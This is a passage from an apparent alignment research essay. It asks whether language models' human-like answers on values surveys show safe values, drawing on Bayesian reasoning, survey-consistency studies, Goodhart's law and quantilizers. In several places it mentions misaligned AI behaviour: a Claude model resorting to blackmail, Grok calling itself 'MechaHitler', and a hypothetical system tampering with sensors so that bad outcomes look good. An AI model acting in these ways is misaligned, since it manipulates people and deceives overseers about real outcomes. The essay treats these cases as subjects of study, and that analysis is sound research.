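In a reply to Yudkowsky, Barnett also asked how capable a system would have to be before the predicted failures began. He proposed two concrete observations that might count against Yudkowsky's theory. In the first, a model matches a human at the 99th percentile on long computer-based tasks, carries out instructions as people intend them, and lets its developers change it or shut it off. In the second, AI-driven research produces nanotechnology good enough to copy a strawberry cell by cell, the copies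 are on sale in shops, and humanity is still alive. Both observations would mostly test whether machines cooperate, so they bear more on adoption than on specification.

### How far should the evidence move anyone?

Bayes' rule helps to locate the disagreement. Let H be the claim under test and E the observation that language models give human-like answers. Then:

odds against H after E = odds against H before E × P(E if H is false) / P(E if H is true)

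The final fraction is the likelihood ratio. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody in the dispute has proposed them.

Suppose the probability of human-like answers is 20% if the specification claim is true (values are hard to specify) and 90% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5 against the claim, so someone who began at even odds should now be about 82% confident that it is false. Someone who began 90% confident that it was true should still be about 67% confident.

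For the sensitivity claim, the two probabilities may be more like 0.9 and 0.95, because a model can learn from human text to answer as people do whether or not small errors would ruin a strongly optimised future. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, which raises a probability of 50% to only 51%.

| Claim under test | P(E) if the claim is true | P(E) if it is false | Chance that it is false, from even odds |
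|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, if the answers were surprising | 0.2 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Specification, if they were expected | 0.85 | 0.9 | 51% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.95 | 51% |

Soares would dispute the 0.2. He recalls a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022 in which people from OpenAI or Anthropic suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He says he predicted that such questions would be no harder for them than any others, which would put him in the second row of the table. Yudkowsky says that in 2007 he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes" if someone had asked whether a superintelligence could predict people's responses to the burning building.

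Neither statement fully settles what they would have expected. By late 2021, GPT-3 had been out for more than a year, so Soares was making his prediction after much of the surprise had passed. Yudkowsky's answer is about superintelligences, and GPT-4 was not one. He has acknowledged that he and his colleagues did not expect GPT-4. Other experts were unsure too. According to *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, leading researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating in 2019 whether AI would ever understand human values. The most prominent systems then learned by trial and error in simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach them about human values.

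E consists of two events: models became good at language while still weak in other ways, and models that were good at language answered moral questions well. The first event surprised people at MIRI, but how early machines master language probably has little to do with how complex human values are. If the first event had a probability of, say, 0.25 whether or not values are hard to specify, it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Soares predicted the second event, and if he was right to be confident, it doesn't change the odds much either.

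Because AI systems acquired language skill early, developers can use a model's moral judgement while they can still correct their systems. This supports Barnett's view that the problem has become easier, even if it does little to settle whether the original claim was wrong.

Whether 0.2 is the right value also depends on what "hard to specify" means. If it means hard to write out by hand, language models are no evidence against the claim, since nobody has written human values out by hand. If it means that no method could capture an ordinary person's judgement in a usable form, 0.2 is too high and human-like answers count heavily against the claim. If it means hard to capture accurately enough for strong optimisation, answers to familiar questions are weak evidence either way. Barnett has good evidence against the second version, but Yudkowsky and Soares now defend something closer to the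 third.

One could also challenge the figures for the sensitivity claim. Someone might think that learning systems tend to acquire human values and that small errors in those values are mostly harmless, much as Grace guessed that values learned from data would preserve most of what matters. This person would expect human-like answers. To get a large likelihood ratio, though, they would also have to think such answers unlikely in a world where small errors are disastrous. It is hard to see why the answers would be unlikely there, since developers train models on human writing in either case.

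The two sides restated their positions in 2025, with more emphasis on models' goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's claim to be friendly reveals little, because its developers trained it until it made that claim. In terms of the formula, friendly answers are very likely whatever the model's goals are. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away any good behaviour. In their example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

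The comparison leaves out that we know a great deal about coworkers in general, and that nobody trained this one to bring in cookies. A better objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour but treat bad behaviour as support for their argument. Their list of evidence for "alien drives" includes a Claude model resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is human rather than alien.

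It can be consistent to treat unfriendly behaviour as stronger evidence than friendly behaviour, but friendly behaviour must still count for something. Suppose a friendly response has a probability of 0.9 if a model's drives are alien and 0.95 if they are human-like, so an unfriendly response has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. From even odds, one unfriendly response raises the chance of alien drives to 67%, while one friendly response lowers it only to 49%. Starting again from even odds, twenty independent friendly responses would lower it to about 25%.

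The weak point in that sum is the assumption that the observations are independent. A thousand friendly conversations with one model all come from the same training, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent observations. Barnett and colleagues partly answer this worry by pointing out that people constantly use models in situations that never appeared in the training data, and often give them new tools and powers. Good behaviour in those situations is stronger evidence, to the extent that they really are new.

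## Do the answers show values a model holds, or only knowledge of what people say?

A survey answer is evidence of a model's values only if those values helped to produce it. Suppose a model rates telling the truth as "very important". It may have picked that option because it was listed first. It may have learned from human writing that people usually say this. Or it may have a disposition to tell the truth, which affects its actions as well as its answers. Several of these explanations can be true at once, as they can for a person taking the same survey.

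Researchers can check for the effect of wording by reordering the options or rephrasing the question. If the answer stays the same, it could still come from either knowledge or a disposition. Further questionnaires will do little to distinguish the two, because anyone who knows how honest people answer can give the same answers. Behaviour is better evidence, because a disposition to be honest should show in tasks where nobody has mentioned honesty, especially when a lie would make the task easier.

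### How much depends on the wording?

Older models' survey answers depended a great deal on the order of the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, the newest of them versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. In one illustration, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past year. It gives A a probability of 82% when A means yes and 80% when A means no. Averaging over the two orders puts the probability of yes close to 50%.

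After this correction, models trained only to predict text gave almost evenly split answers to every question. Models tuned for conversation varied more. But even the GPT-4 version that best matched the census figures gave answers closer to them than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to resemble whichever groups are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, and it explains some of what Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023. The text-prediction models in the 2023 study seemed closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, which are the groups with the most evenly split answers in their categories. A model can resemble a group in this way without holding any opinions. The census questions are an odd test, though, because a model has no information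 about whether "this person" has given birth, and an even split may be the most sensible answer.

Later models are also sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four-point answer scales. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. This is a serious problem for claims about which country a model resembles. It matters less for the survey argument, because individuals differ much more than national averages do, and a shift of this size could be small compared with the difference between two people in the same country.

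*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. The study used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare models' answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Its measure of inconsistency runs from 0, when the answers never change, to a maximum of about 0.46 for a question with two options. Across related questions on the same topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants 0.29. Llama 3's consistency also varied by topic, much as people's did. Its answers hardly changed on women's rights but often conflicted on euthanasia.

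The comparison somewhat favors the models, because a person's answer counts as all or nothing while a model's answer is a set of probabilities. Someone who is torn over euthanasia and says yes once and no once gets the worst possible score, but a model that moves from 51% yes to 49% yes gets a nearly perfect one. This may also be why models trained only to predict text were generally more consistent than their conversational versions. If such a model splits its probability evenly every time, it scores as consistent even though it favors no answer.

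The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Moore and colleagues mostly asked whether a model supports or opposes something, while Khan and colleagues used scales on which moving from "very important" to "rather important" counts as a change. Large models' answers could well stay on the same side of a question while varying in strength. That would fit the finding by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who studied 106 models, that answers vary around a stable centre.

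The procedure matters as well as the wording. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models from 2023 and 2024, in English, German and Czech. He compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. The models either gave a number immediately or reasoned step by step first, and they either sampled their answers at random or always gave the most likely one.

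When one Mistral model reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about the same as the difference between Western countries. When it reasoned first but always gave its most likely answer, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the largest difference between any two of the countries (0.069, between Germany and Iran).

### How the answers hang together

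Libovický also asked whether a model's answers correlate the way people's do. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society are more likely to say mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the average answer to both questions without reproducing this correlation, as these invented figures show.

| | Yes to both | No to both | Yes to one only | Correlation |
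|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Model A, asked 100 times | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B, asked 100 times | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

In every row, half the answers to each question are yes. The people and runs with only one yes are split equally between the two questions. Comparing averages would give both models a perfect score, even though Model A exaggerates the connection between the two answers and Model B shows none.

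Libovický's measure, the self-correlation distance, picks up this difference. He calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for a country and across repeated runs for a model. This gives a table of correlations for each, and the distance between two tables is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries:

distance = √ Σ (model correlation − human correlation)²

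The distances mean little on their own but can be compared with one another. The human populations are between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the models are between 1.1 and 2.1 from people. The Mistral setting that came close to Americans' average answers had a distance of 1.62, because its answers were much more tightly connected to one another than people's are. Llama 3 matched the averages less well but the connections better, and had a distance of 1.29. Across all settings, a closer match to the averages tended to come with a worse match to the connections.

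A model with real values would not necessarily do well on this test. The correlations between people's answers exist because people differ. If one person with settled opinions filled in the survey a hundred times, their answers would barely vary, and they would score badly too because the little variation left would be mostly noise. The test therefore shows that repeated runs of these models do not resemble a human population, but it does not show whether a model has values of its own.

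The excess connection between answers is more informative. Each run was a single conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers. One explanation is that when a model happens to start with a traditional answer, it continues as a thoroughly traditional person would. If so, the answers reflect what the model knows about types of people more than any fixed outlook.

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence of such knowledge. The researchers used a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. In people, neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together, and opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. The researchers ran six models 300 times under each of several prompts, mapped the correlations between values, and measured how far each map was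 from the human circle, with 0 as a perfect fit.

With the plain questionnaire, the misfit was between 0.42 and 0.92. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the prompt told the models to answer as a person with one priority, such as protecting the natural environment. The models then scored neighbouring values high and opposite values low, although the prompt did not mention them. So the models had learned which values go together in people and could produce the profile of almost anyone.

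Rozen and colleagues conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. The poor fit under the plain prompt only weakly supports this, again because one individual asked 300 times would not produce the circle either. Their better evidence is that models sometimes gave conflicting answers to questions about the same value. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

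### Do stated values predict choices?

Several studies have compared the values a model states with the actions it chooses in ordinary situations. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in settings such as work in India or religion in the United States. Separately, they had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They call the gap between stated values and chosen actions alarming. On their main measure, the F1 score, a perfect match would get 1 and random answers about 0.3. The models' average scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

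The raw counts look much better. Only 14% to 19% of the pairs were mismatched. The two results are compatible because of how the score works:

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

B is the number of cases in which the model rejected a value in both tasks, and M is the number of mismatches. The score leaves out the cases in which the model endorsed a value both times, which are the great majority. A model that endorses most values can therefore get a low score even with few mismatches. GPT-4o had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini but a lower score.

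Some agreement would arise by chance, since models endorse most values in both tasks. If a model endorsed 80% of the values in each task, and its answers in one were unrelated to its answers in the other, about 32% of the pairs would be mismatched. Most of the models had mismatch rates well below that.

Some of the mismatches may also come from faulty labels. In one example, a model rejects "social power" at work but chooses to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, although many managers who dislike dominating people do these things. When they asked people from the relevant countries to check a sample of the actions, those reviewers judged 88% correct, so labeling errors could explain a fair share of the gap.

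A test in which a model chooses a described action is still a kind of questionnaire. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) argues that such tests reveal little about what a model does in open conversation, because they name the value in the prompt and offer fixed options.

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models and 47 Americans filled in a standard values questionnaire and then chose what to do in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The test did not name the values. In one dilemma, a parent's former partner plans to take their three-year-old to play on a bouncy castle at a new girlfriend's house without consulting the parent, as the two had agreed to do. The parent has four options, each expressing a different value, including insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement.

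The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation is based on two lists of only ten values, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The study suggests that a questionnaire is a poor guide to the choices both models and people make in these dilemmas.

The models' choices were more like people's than their questionnaire answers were. Averaged over each group, the models' choices correlated with people's at 0.99, against 0.91 for the questionnaire. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the choices also varied less, by 2.5% compared with 9.3% for questionnaire scores. This favors the view that models have absorbed human priorities, because the weak link between answers and choices doesn't come from strange choices. But every pair of models also agreed almost perfectly, while some pairs of people had nearly opposite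 profiles. One possible reason is that the test partly measures which option is the best advice. A model could choose to propose a meeting, for example, just because that is sensible whatever one's values are.

Models' choices are not always so steady. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models to explain their rating before giving it significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

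The answer options can change the result even more. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values in the abstract and compared the rankings with the models' choices in high-stakes dilemmas, though the lesson about measurement is general. When models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation for one large Llama model was about 0.2. When models could also answer "depends" or call two values equal in the abstract part, that model's correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because the ranking then used only preferences it gave without being forced to choose. When models had these options in both parts, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they made too few definite choices to rank.

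A forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated lives in some countries above lives in others when it had no neutral option, but chose the neutral option every time it had one. A person forced to choose might also give a ranking they would never volunteer.

No single figure measures the value–action gap. The volunteered preferences in the study by Mahajan and colleagues are the best case for taking expressed values seriously, particularly because they predicted choices better in more capable models. That improvement is hard to explain if answers are only an effect of wording.

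### Knowing and caring

Even if a model's answers predicted its everyday choices well, sceptics would still say that it knows what people value but doesn't care. This is the adoption claim applied to surveys. Knowing that people value honesty means being able to say so, to recognise honest acts and to predict how people react to lies. A system cares about honesty in the sense that matters here, whether or not it feels anything, if it gives weight to honesty in its choices even when nobody asks about it and lying would make another of its goals easier to reach.

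A language model could give human-like survey answers whether or not it cared about any of the values in them, just as a job applicant can learn a company's values from its website and give perfect answers about them in the interview. The model has learned from far more text than the applicant has read, and its developers have rewarded it for answers that people approve of. In one test of this knowledge, Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of their models to pick the action that best expressed it. The models were right about 89% of the time on average, and about 84% of the time for benevolence and achievement, which were harder.

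The opposing case draws on what models do outside surveys. People use them every day to write, plan and solve problems, and if a model is regularly honest and considerate in this work, then honesty and consideration do seem to influence what it chooses. We can find out what people care about only by watching what they say and do. Anyone who thinks that a well-behaved model really cares about something else should be able to say what that is and when it would change the model's behaviour.

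People's survey answers are also an imperfect guide to their conduct. The term "value–action gap" comes from research on human behaviour, including studies of why people who favour recycling don't always recycle. Huang and colleagues showed participants the same dilemma twice with the options in a different order, and the participants made the same choice only 69% of the time. If a weak link between answers and choices showed that a model's values were fake, it would also show that most people's values were fake.

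This is a good answer to anyone who treats the gap as proof that models don't care, but it doesn't show that models and people are alike. People often fail to act on their values because doing so takes effort, money or courage. Ticking a box about a stranger's dilemma takes none of these, so the gap that Huang and colleagues found in both people and models probably reflects a difference between the two tests. We know from other evidence that people sometimes make sacrifices for what they value, and a multiple-choice test can't provide such evidence about a model.

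A model's everyday conduct provides some evidence that it holds the values it expresses, but less than it seems to. In most ordinary tasks, training also rewarded honesty and consideration, so a model that cares about the people it helps will behave much like one that only aims to produce the kind of response its training favoured. Good conduct is evidence against the idea that a model's expressed values have nothing to do with what it does, but it hardly helps researchers tell these two kinds of model apart. For that, they need cases in which the two would act differently, such as one where a false answer would please the user and nobody would ever find out.

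## Can two value systems agree on a survey and still want different futures?

Two value systems can give the same answer to every question in a survey and still favor very different futures. Even if a model holds the values it states, rather than just knowing what people say, its values could differ from people's in cases nobody has asked about. A system that searches hard for the best outcome may end up in those cases. This reply to the survey argument is logically sound, but it shows only that such a divergence is possible. How likely it is depends on where the values differ and how the system searches.

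### When small errors are harmless

A system that lacks people's exact values optimises a proxy, which is a measurable or learned stand-in for what people really value. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let P(s) be the proxy's score for it. Suppose the two are never more than e apart for any outcome the system could bring about. If p is the outcome with the highest proxy score and b is the outcome that is truly best, then:

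U(p) ≥ P(p) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because the two scores are always within e of each other. The middle step holds because no outcome has a higher proxy score than p. Choosing p therefore loses at most 2e. If values run from 0 to 1 and e is 0.01, the result is within 0.02 of the best possible future. The proof does not depend on the number of outcomes, so the guarantee holds however powerful the search is.

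The essay *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that a system maximising the correct value function plus any error term that always lies between 0 and 1 loses at most one unit of true value. This loss hardly matters if one unit is a small amount of value. The essay concludes that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but fairly robust afterwards.

Two futures can also look completely different but be almost equally good. Suppose a person values a unit of science at 0.51 and a unit of art at 0.49, and a model has the reverse weights. With one unit of resources, the person would fund only science and the model only art. Each would value the other's future at 0.49, compared with 0.51 for their own. Value fragility requires each future to be poor by the other party's standard, so this example doesn't show it.

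### What a survey can rule out

The proof requires the proxy to be close to true value for every outcome, but a survey can show only that it is close on average over the familiar cases its designers included.

A proxy could score 1,000,000 possible outcomes and be exactly right about all but 100, which it scores at 1 although they are worth 0. The best outcome is worth 0.9. The average error is only 0.0001, and someone who checks 200 outcomes at random has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰) of finding an error. They would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. But a system that maximises the proxy always picks one of the 100, because nothing else scores as high, so it gets an outcome worth 0 instead of 0.9. The 2e bound doesn't help, because e, the largest error, is 1.

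A less thorough system does much better with the same proxy. Suppose the true values of the other outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the system chooses at random from those with the highest proxy scores.

| The system chooses at random from | Chance of picking one of the 100 errors | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| The top 10% | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| The top 1% | 1% | 0.89 |
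| The top 0.1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| The top 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

Stricter selection helps at first and then does harm. The same thing happens if the system picks the highest-scoring of several random outcomes. With 100 outcomes, it has a 1% chance of picking an error. With 10,000, the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain.

If a model answers 200 survey questions in a row correctly, we can be 95% confident only that it would get fewer than about 1.5% of such questions wrong. A search through a million options can find errors far rarer than that. A perfect survey result is therefore good evidence about how the model chooses from a handful of similar options, but weak evidence about what it would choose in a search through millions.

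Real surveys also differ from random checks, and can be worse or better at finding errors. If all the errors lie among outcomes that no survey covers, no number of ordinary questions will reveal them. But errors often have a common cause, and then one well-chosen question about that cause could expose all of them.

### Outcomes that only look good

One well-known version of the objection accepts the 2e bound but denies that real proxies meet its condition. A system that learns what people want by having them compare outcomes may learn a score that is right in ordinary situations. But the system could tamper with the sensors through which people see the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. People would approve of what they saw, so the outcome would score highly. The score's errors are rare but very large, so it is "slightly wrong" only in the sense that it is rarely wrong.

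More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. If a real success and a fake one produce identical sensor readings, any score based on those readings is the same for both. If the real success is worth 1 and the fake is worth 0, the score is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. So e is at least 0.5, and the bound allows a loss of 1, the largest possible. Even a perfect prediction of people's answers would have this flaw, because the people would be wrong too.

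An opinion survey is unlikely to reveal the problem. A language model asked whether it is acceptable to fake sensor readings will very probably answer no, and that answer may reflect its values. The failure occurs when nothing in the model's input reveals that the readings are fake. Without that information, a person with excellent values would make the same mistake, so part of the problem is a lack of information. It becomes a problem of values if training has made the system favor how things look. In nearly all familiar cases, what looks good is good, so questions about those cases can't show whether the system favors good outcomes or the appearance of them.

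### Why extreme outcomes are different

Goodhart's law is usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. In extremal Goodhart, a proxy tracks true value in ordinary cases, but outcomes with extreme proxy scores are so different that the relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was only an approximation that fit the observed range. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as it does between height and wind speed above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

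Regressional Goodhart is milder than extremal Goodhart, which can leave a winner with no merit at all. The regressional effect occurs whenever someone picks the highest of many noisy scores. The winner has usually been lucky as well as good, so it tends to be less good than it looks. For example, the person with the strongest grip probably doesn't have the strongest arms, but will still have strong arms.

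Carlsmith considers how extremal Goodhart could support value fragility. The argument is that the correlation between two similar value systems disappears over a large enough range of outcomes, so knowing that an outcome has the highest possible score on one system doesn't help us predict its score on the other. We should then expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is not good at all. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as airtight, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation would disappear.

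He illustrates the worry with a contrast from the blogger Scott Alexander. In everyday cases, moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people developed all these systems from the same familiar examples. In extreme cases, they disagree. Utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then run to opposite sides of the map. Most survey questions are about everyday cases, where the systems agree.

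The contrast shows that value systems can agree in ordinary cases and still diverge in extreme ones. It is less convincing as a prediction about language models, because the systems that diverge are simple theories that each promote one ordinary concern at the expense of the rest. Most people find both extremes horrible, and a model trained on their writing will usually give the same answer. If a model has learned the whole mixture of human concerns, including the horror at extremes, it isn't committed to taking any one of them to an extreme.

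The objection must then be about outcomes that nobody has imagined, where the model's mixture of values probably differs from ours. But people have no settled opinion about many of these outcomes, so it isn't always clear what the right answer would be or how wrong the model is.

### Leaving out one part of value

*On the fragility of values* includes a simple model of the kind of mistake in Yudkowsky's examples. The value of a future, U, is the lowest of a hundred scores for things such as friendship, love and autonomy. A programmer writes down the same rule but forgets autonomy, which gives V. A system that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U will probably be zero too.

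On random outcomes, V and U would be hard to tell apart. If the hundred scores vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, V and U differ only when autonomy is the lowest score, which happens 1% of the time. The average difference is about 0.0001, the same as the average error in the million-outcome example. But in a future where autonomy scores 0 and everything else scores 1, V is 1 and U is 0. The essay therefore treats V and U as far apart, even though the programmer's mistake was a single omission.

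Readers of the essay objected that a system can produce a lot of something it isn't optimizing for, as modern economies do with carbon dioxide. Autonomy might survive because it helps bring about things the system does optimize for. Another objection is that taking the lowest score is a strange way to combine values, because it would reject a thousandfold improvement in 99 of the components if this made the lowest one very slightly worse.

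This second objection matters more because the result depends on how the components combine. If U were the average of the hundred scores, leaving one out could lower U by at most 0.01. Yudkowsky's examples rely on something closer to the lowest-score rule. That rule seems right for consciousness, but it is harder to believe that it holds for every item on the long list of things people value.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses omissions more generally, using a model in which resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the features that matter. Maximising the proxy eventually pushes every feature it ignores to the lowest possible level, because anything spent on those features could be spent on the ones it counts. But this does not necessarily leave people worse off than they are now.

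In one example, true value is happiness plus beauty. The best feasible future has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that counts only happiness ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is worse than a present with 3 of each, but slightly better than a present with 2 of each. According to Neth, maximizing a proxy that ignores a feature is sure to make things worse than they are now if the world already has some of that feature and no gain elsewhere could make up for losing all of it.

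A language model probably doesn't omit a value completely, however. Someone could expose V's omission by asking it to compare two worlds that differ only in autonomy, and language models can answer questions like that sensibly. A survey is more likely to miss an error in a value the model does have. For example, a model's concept of autonomy might match ours in every familiar case but also count people as autonomous when a machine has shaped all their wishes in advance.

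### Which kind of closeness matters?

Readers of Grace's essay discussed at length her guess that learned values would preserve most of what matters. One sceptical reader argued that calling two value systems close makes no sense until someone has said how to measure the distance between them. Two futures that an AI represents as nearly identical could be disastrously different to a person. Values might survive errors that are small as people would measure them, but not errors that are small by some simple mathematical measure, and nobody knows how to write down the measure people would use.

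A more optimistic reader replied that machine learning is good at finding measures nobody can write down. Simple rules for recognising speech or objects are fragile too, but trained systems do both well. The sceptic answered that these systems learn whatever helps them predict, which may not be what people care about. For instance, some image classifiers misidentify a picture after changes that people would hardly notice.

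The optimist blamed this on poor data, and expected a system to learn roughly the human concept of a tree if it could also touch things, hear them and see how they respond. The sceptic agreed about trees but did not expect the same to be true of values. Checking that a machine's concepts matched human ones was also a problem.

The optimist was asking what training would probably produce, and the sceptic was asking what engineers could guarantee. The sceptic compared the problem to designing the largest bridge ever built. A good record with smaller bridges is comforting, but a responsible engineer would still want to simulate the new design.

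Human-like survey answers support the optimist's prediction. They suggest that training on text has captured much of how people judge which outcomes are similar, for values as well as for concepts such as trees, though mainly in familiar cases. But they don't give the sceptic a guarantee, because nobody yet has a reliable way to predict how a model's values would apply in extreme cases.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives another example of how two value functions can be close by one measure and far apart by another. Putting a minus sign in front of a value function barely changes its description, but a system with the new function would aim for the worst possible outcome. This is a clear case of fragility, but a survey would reveal it immediately because the model's answers would be reversed. Other small changes move the best outcome only slightly. The note suggests that some of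 the approximate values an AI might realistically acquire would lead to catastrophe and others to a good future.

### Where would the errors be?

The damage a proxy does depends on how often it makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a proxy's score as true value plus an error, and study the outcomes with the highest scores.

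If value and error both follow bell curves, high scores mostly reflect true value. For example, if the two are independent and the error's variance is a hundredth of the value's, about 99% of an extremely high score is true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The proxy gradually stops being useful for ranking the best outcomes against one another, but optimising it harder still produces better outcomes.

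This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are rare but much more common than enormous true values. A very high score then almost certainly results from an error. If the errors are unrelated to true value, the top-scoring outcomes will be about as good as average ones. If the largest errors occur where true value is low, the top-scoring outcomes can be far worse than average. In a version of one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, outcomes are worth 1 on average, but those that score above 100 are worth only about 0.0001. Tampered sensors are an instance of this second case, because they produce high scores when things are going badly.

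We do not know which pattern fits a language model's moral judgement. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the harmful pattern is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research into how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications, which would provide the evidence needed here. Ratings on a fixed scale can't have unlimited errors, but the million-outcome example shows that limited errors can still be harmful.

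Errors in a proxy aren't enough to justify pessimism. As *All I know is Goodhart* points out, if the true value is as likely to lie above the proxy's score as the same distance below it, the possible errors cancel out, and maximising the proxy is the best anyone can do with the information available. Pessimism is justified only if there is a reason to expect high scores in particular to be too high.

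The article *Goodhart's Curse*, named after a term Yudkowsky coined, gives an example. Suppose five actions are each worth 10, and a system's estimates of them are typically off by 2. Five other actions are each worth −20, and its estimates of them are typically off by 100. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the ten is for one of the −20 actions about 90% of the time.

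Errors can cancel out for each action but still not for the action ranked highest, because ranking highest is itself a sign that its estimate was too high. A careful system could lower its less certain estimates, but it would have to know which ones they were. According to the article, however, nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the problem arises.

### How hard does the system search?

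Value is fragile to the extent that changing a system's values makes the future worse by human standards. How much worse depends on the particular change and on how the system acts. Flawed values might be disastrous in a system that maximises them, but not in one that searches less hard for ways to satisfy them or asks permission before doing anything irreversible.

The amount of optimisation matters even for a system that does maximise. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates the claim that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, which may differ from goal to goal, from the stronger claim that a single level is dangerous for all wrong goals. The first claim could be true and the danger still small, if a goal as good as a language model's became dangerous only at a level of optimisation that no system will reach.

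Definitions of catastrophe under unlimited optimisation leave this question open. For example, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* counts a goal as catastrophic if, as a system's power grows, the value people can expect eventually falls below some level and stays there. This definition does not settle whether real systems would become that powerful.

Developers could also build systems that stop short of the maximum, an approach called mild optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a design by Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy score, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Picking from the top 1% makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the original distribution. In the million-outcome example,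 this raises the chance of picking one of the 100 errors from 0.01% to 1%, the largest increase the limit allows.

The protection weakens with repetition, because a 1% risk on each choice becomes a 63% risk over a hundred independent choices. Taylor found that standard quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary actions can have extremely good or bad results.

*When to use quantilization* explains that the best method depends on where the hidden losses are. If they are limited for every action, the system might as well maximise, much as the 2e bound suggests. If they are limited on average among ordinary actions but could be unlimited elsewhere, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If they could be unlimited even among ordinary actions, only imitating people offers any guarantee.

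Human-like survey answers are much more reassuring about a system that acts like a quantilizer than about one that maximises. Most of a quantilizer's choices would be close to things people already do, so agreement in familiar cases would cover much of the situations it faces. But it would give up any outcome that requires going far beyond what people do, and competing developers would have a reason to let their systems search harder.

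## Would the values of another person pass the same test?

The survey argument uses the human range as a benchmark for safety. This assumes that a future strongly optimised for a stranger's values would be fairly good, but the usual argument for value fragility gives no reason to think it would be.

### A region and not a point

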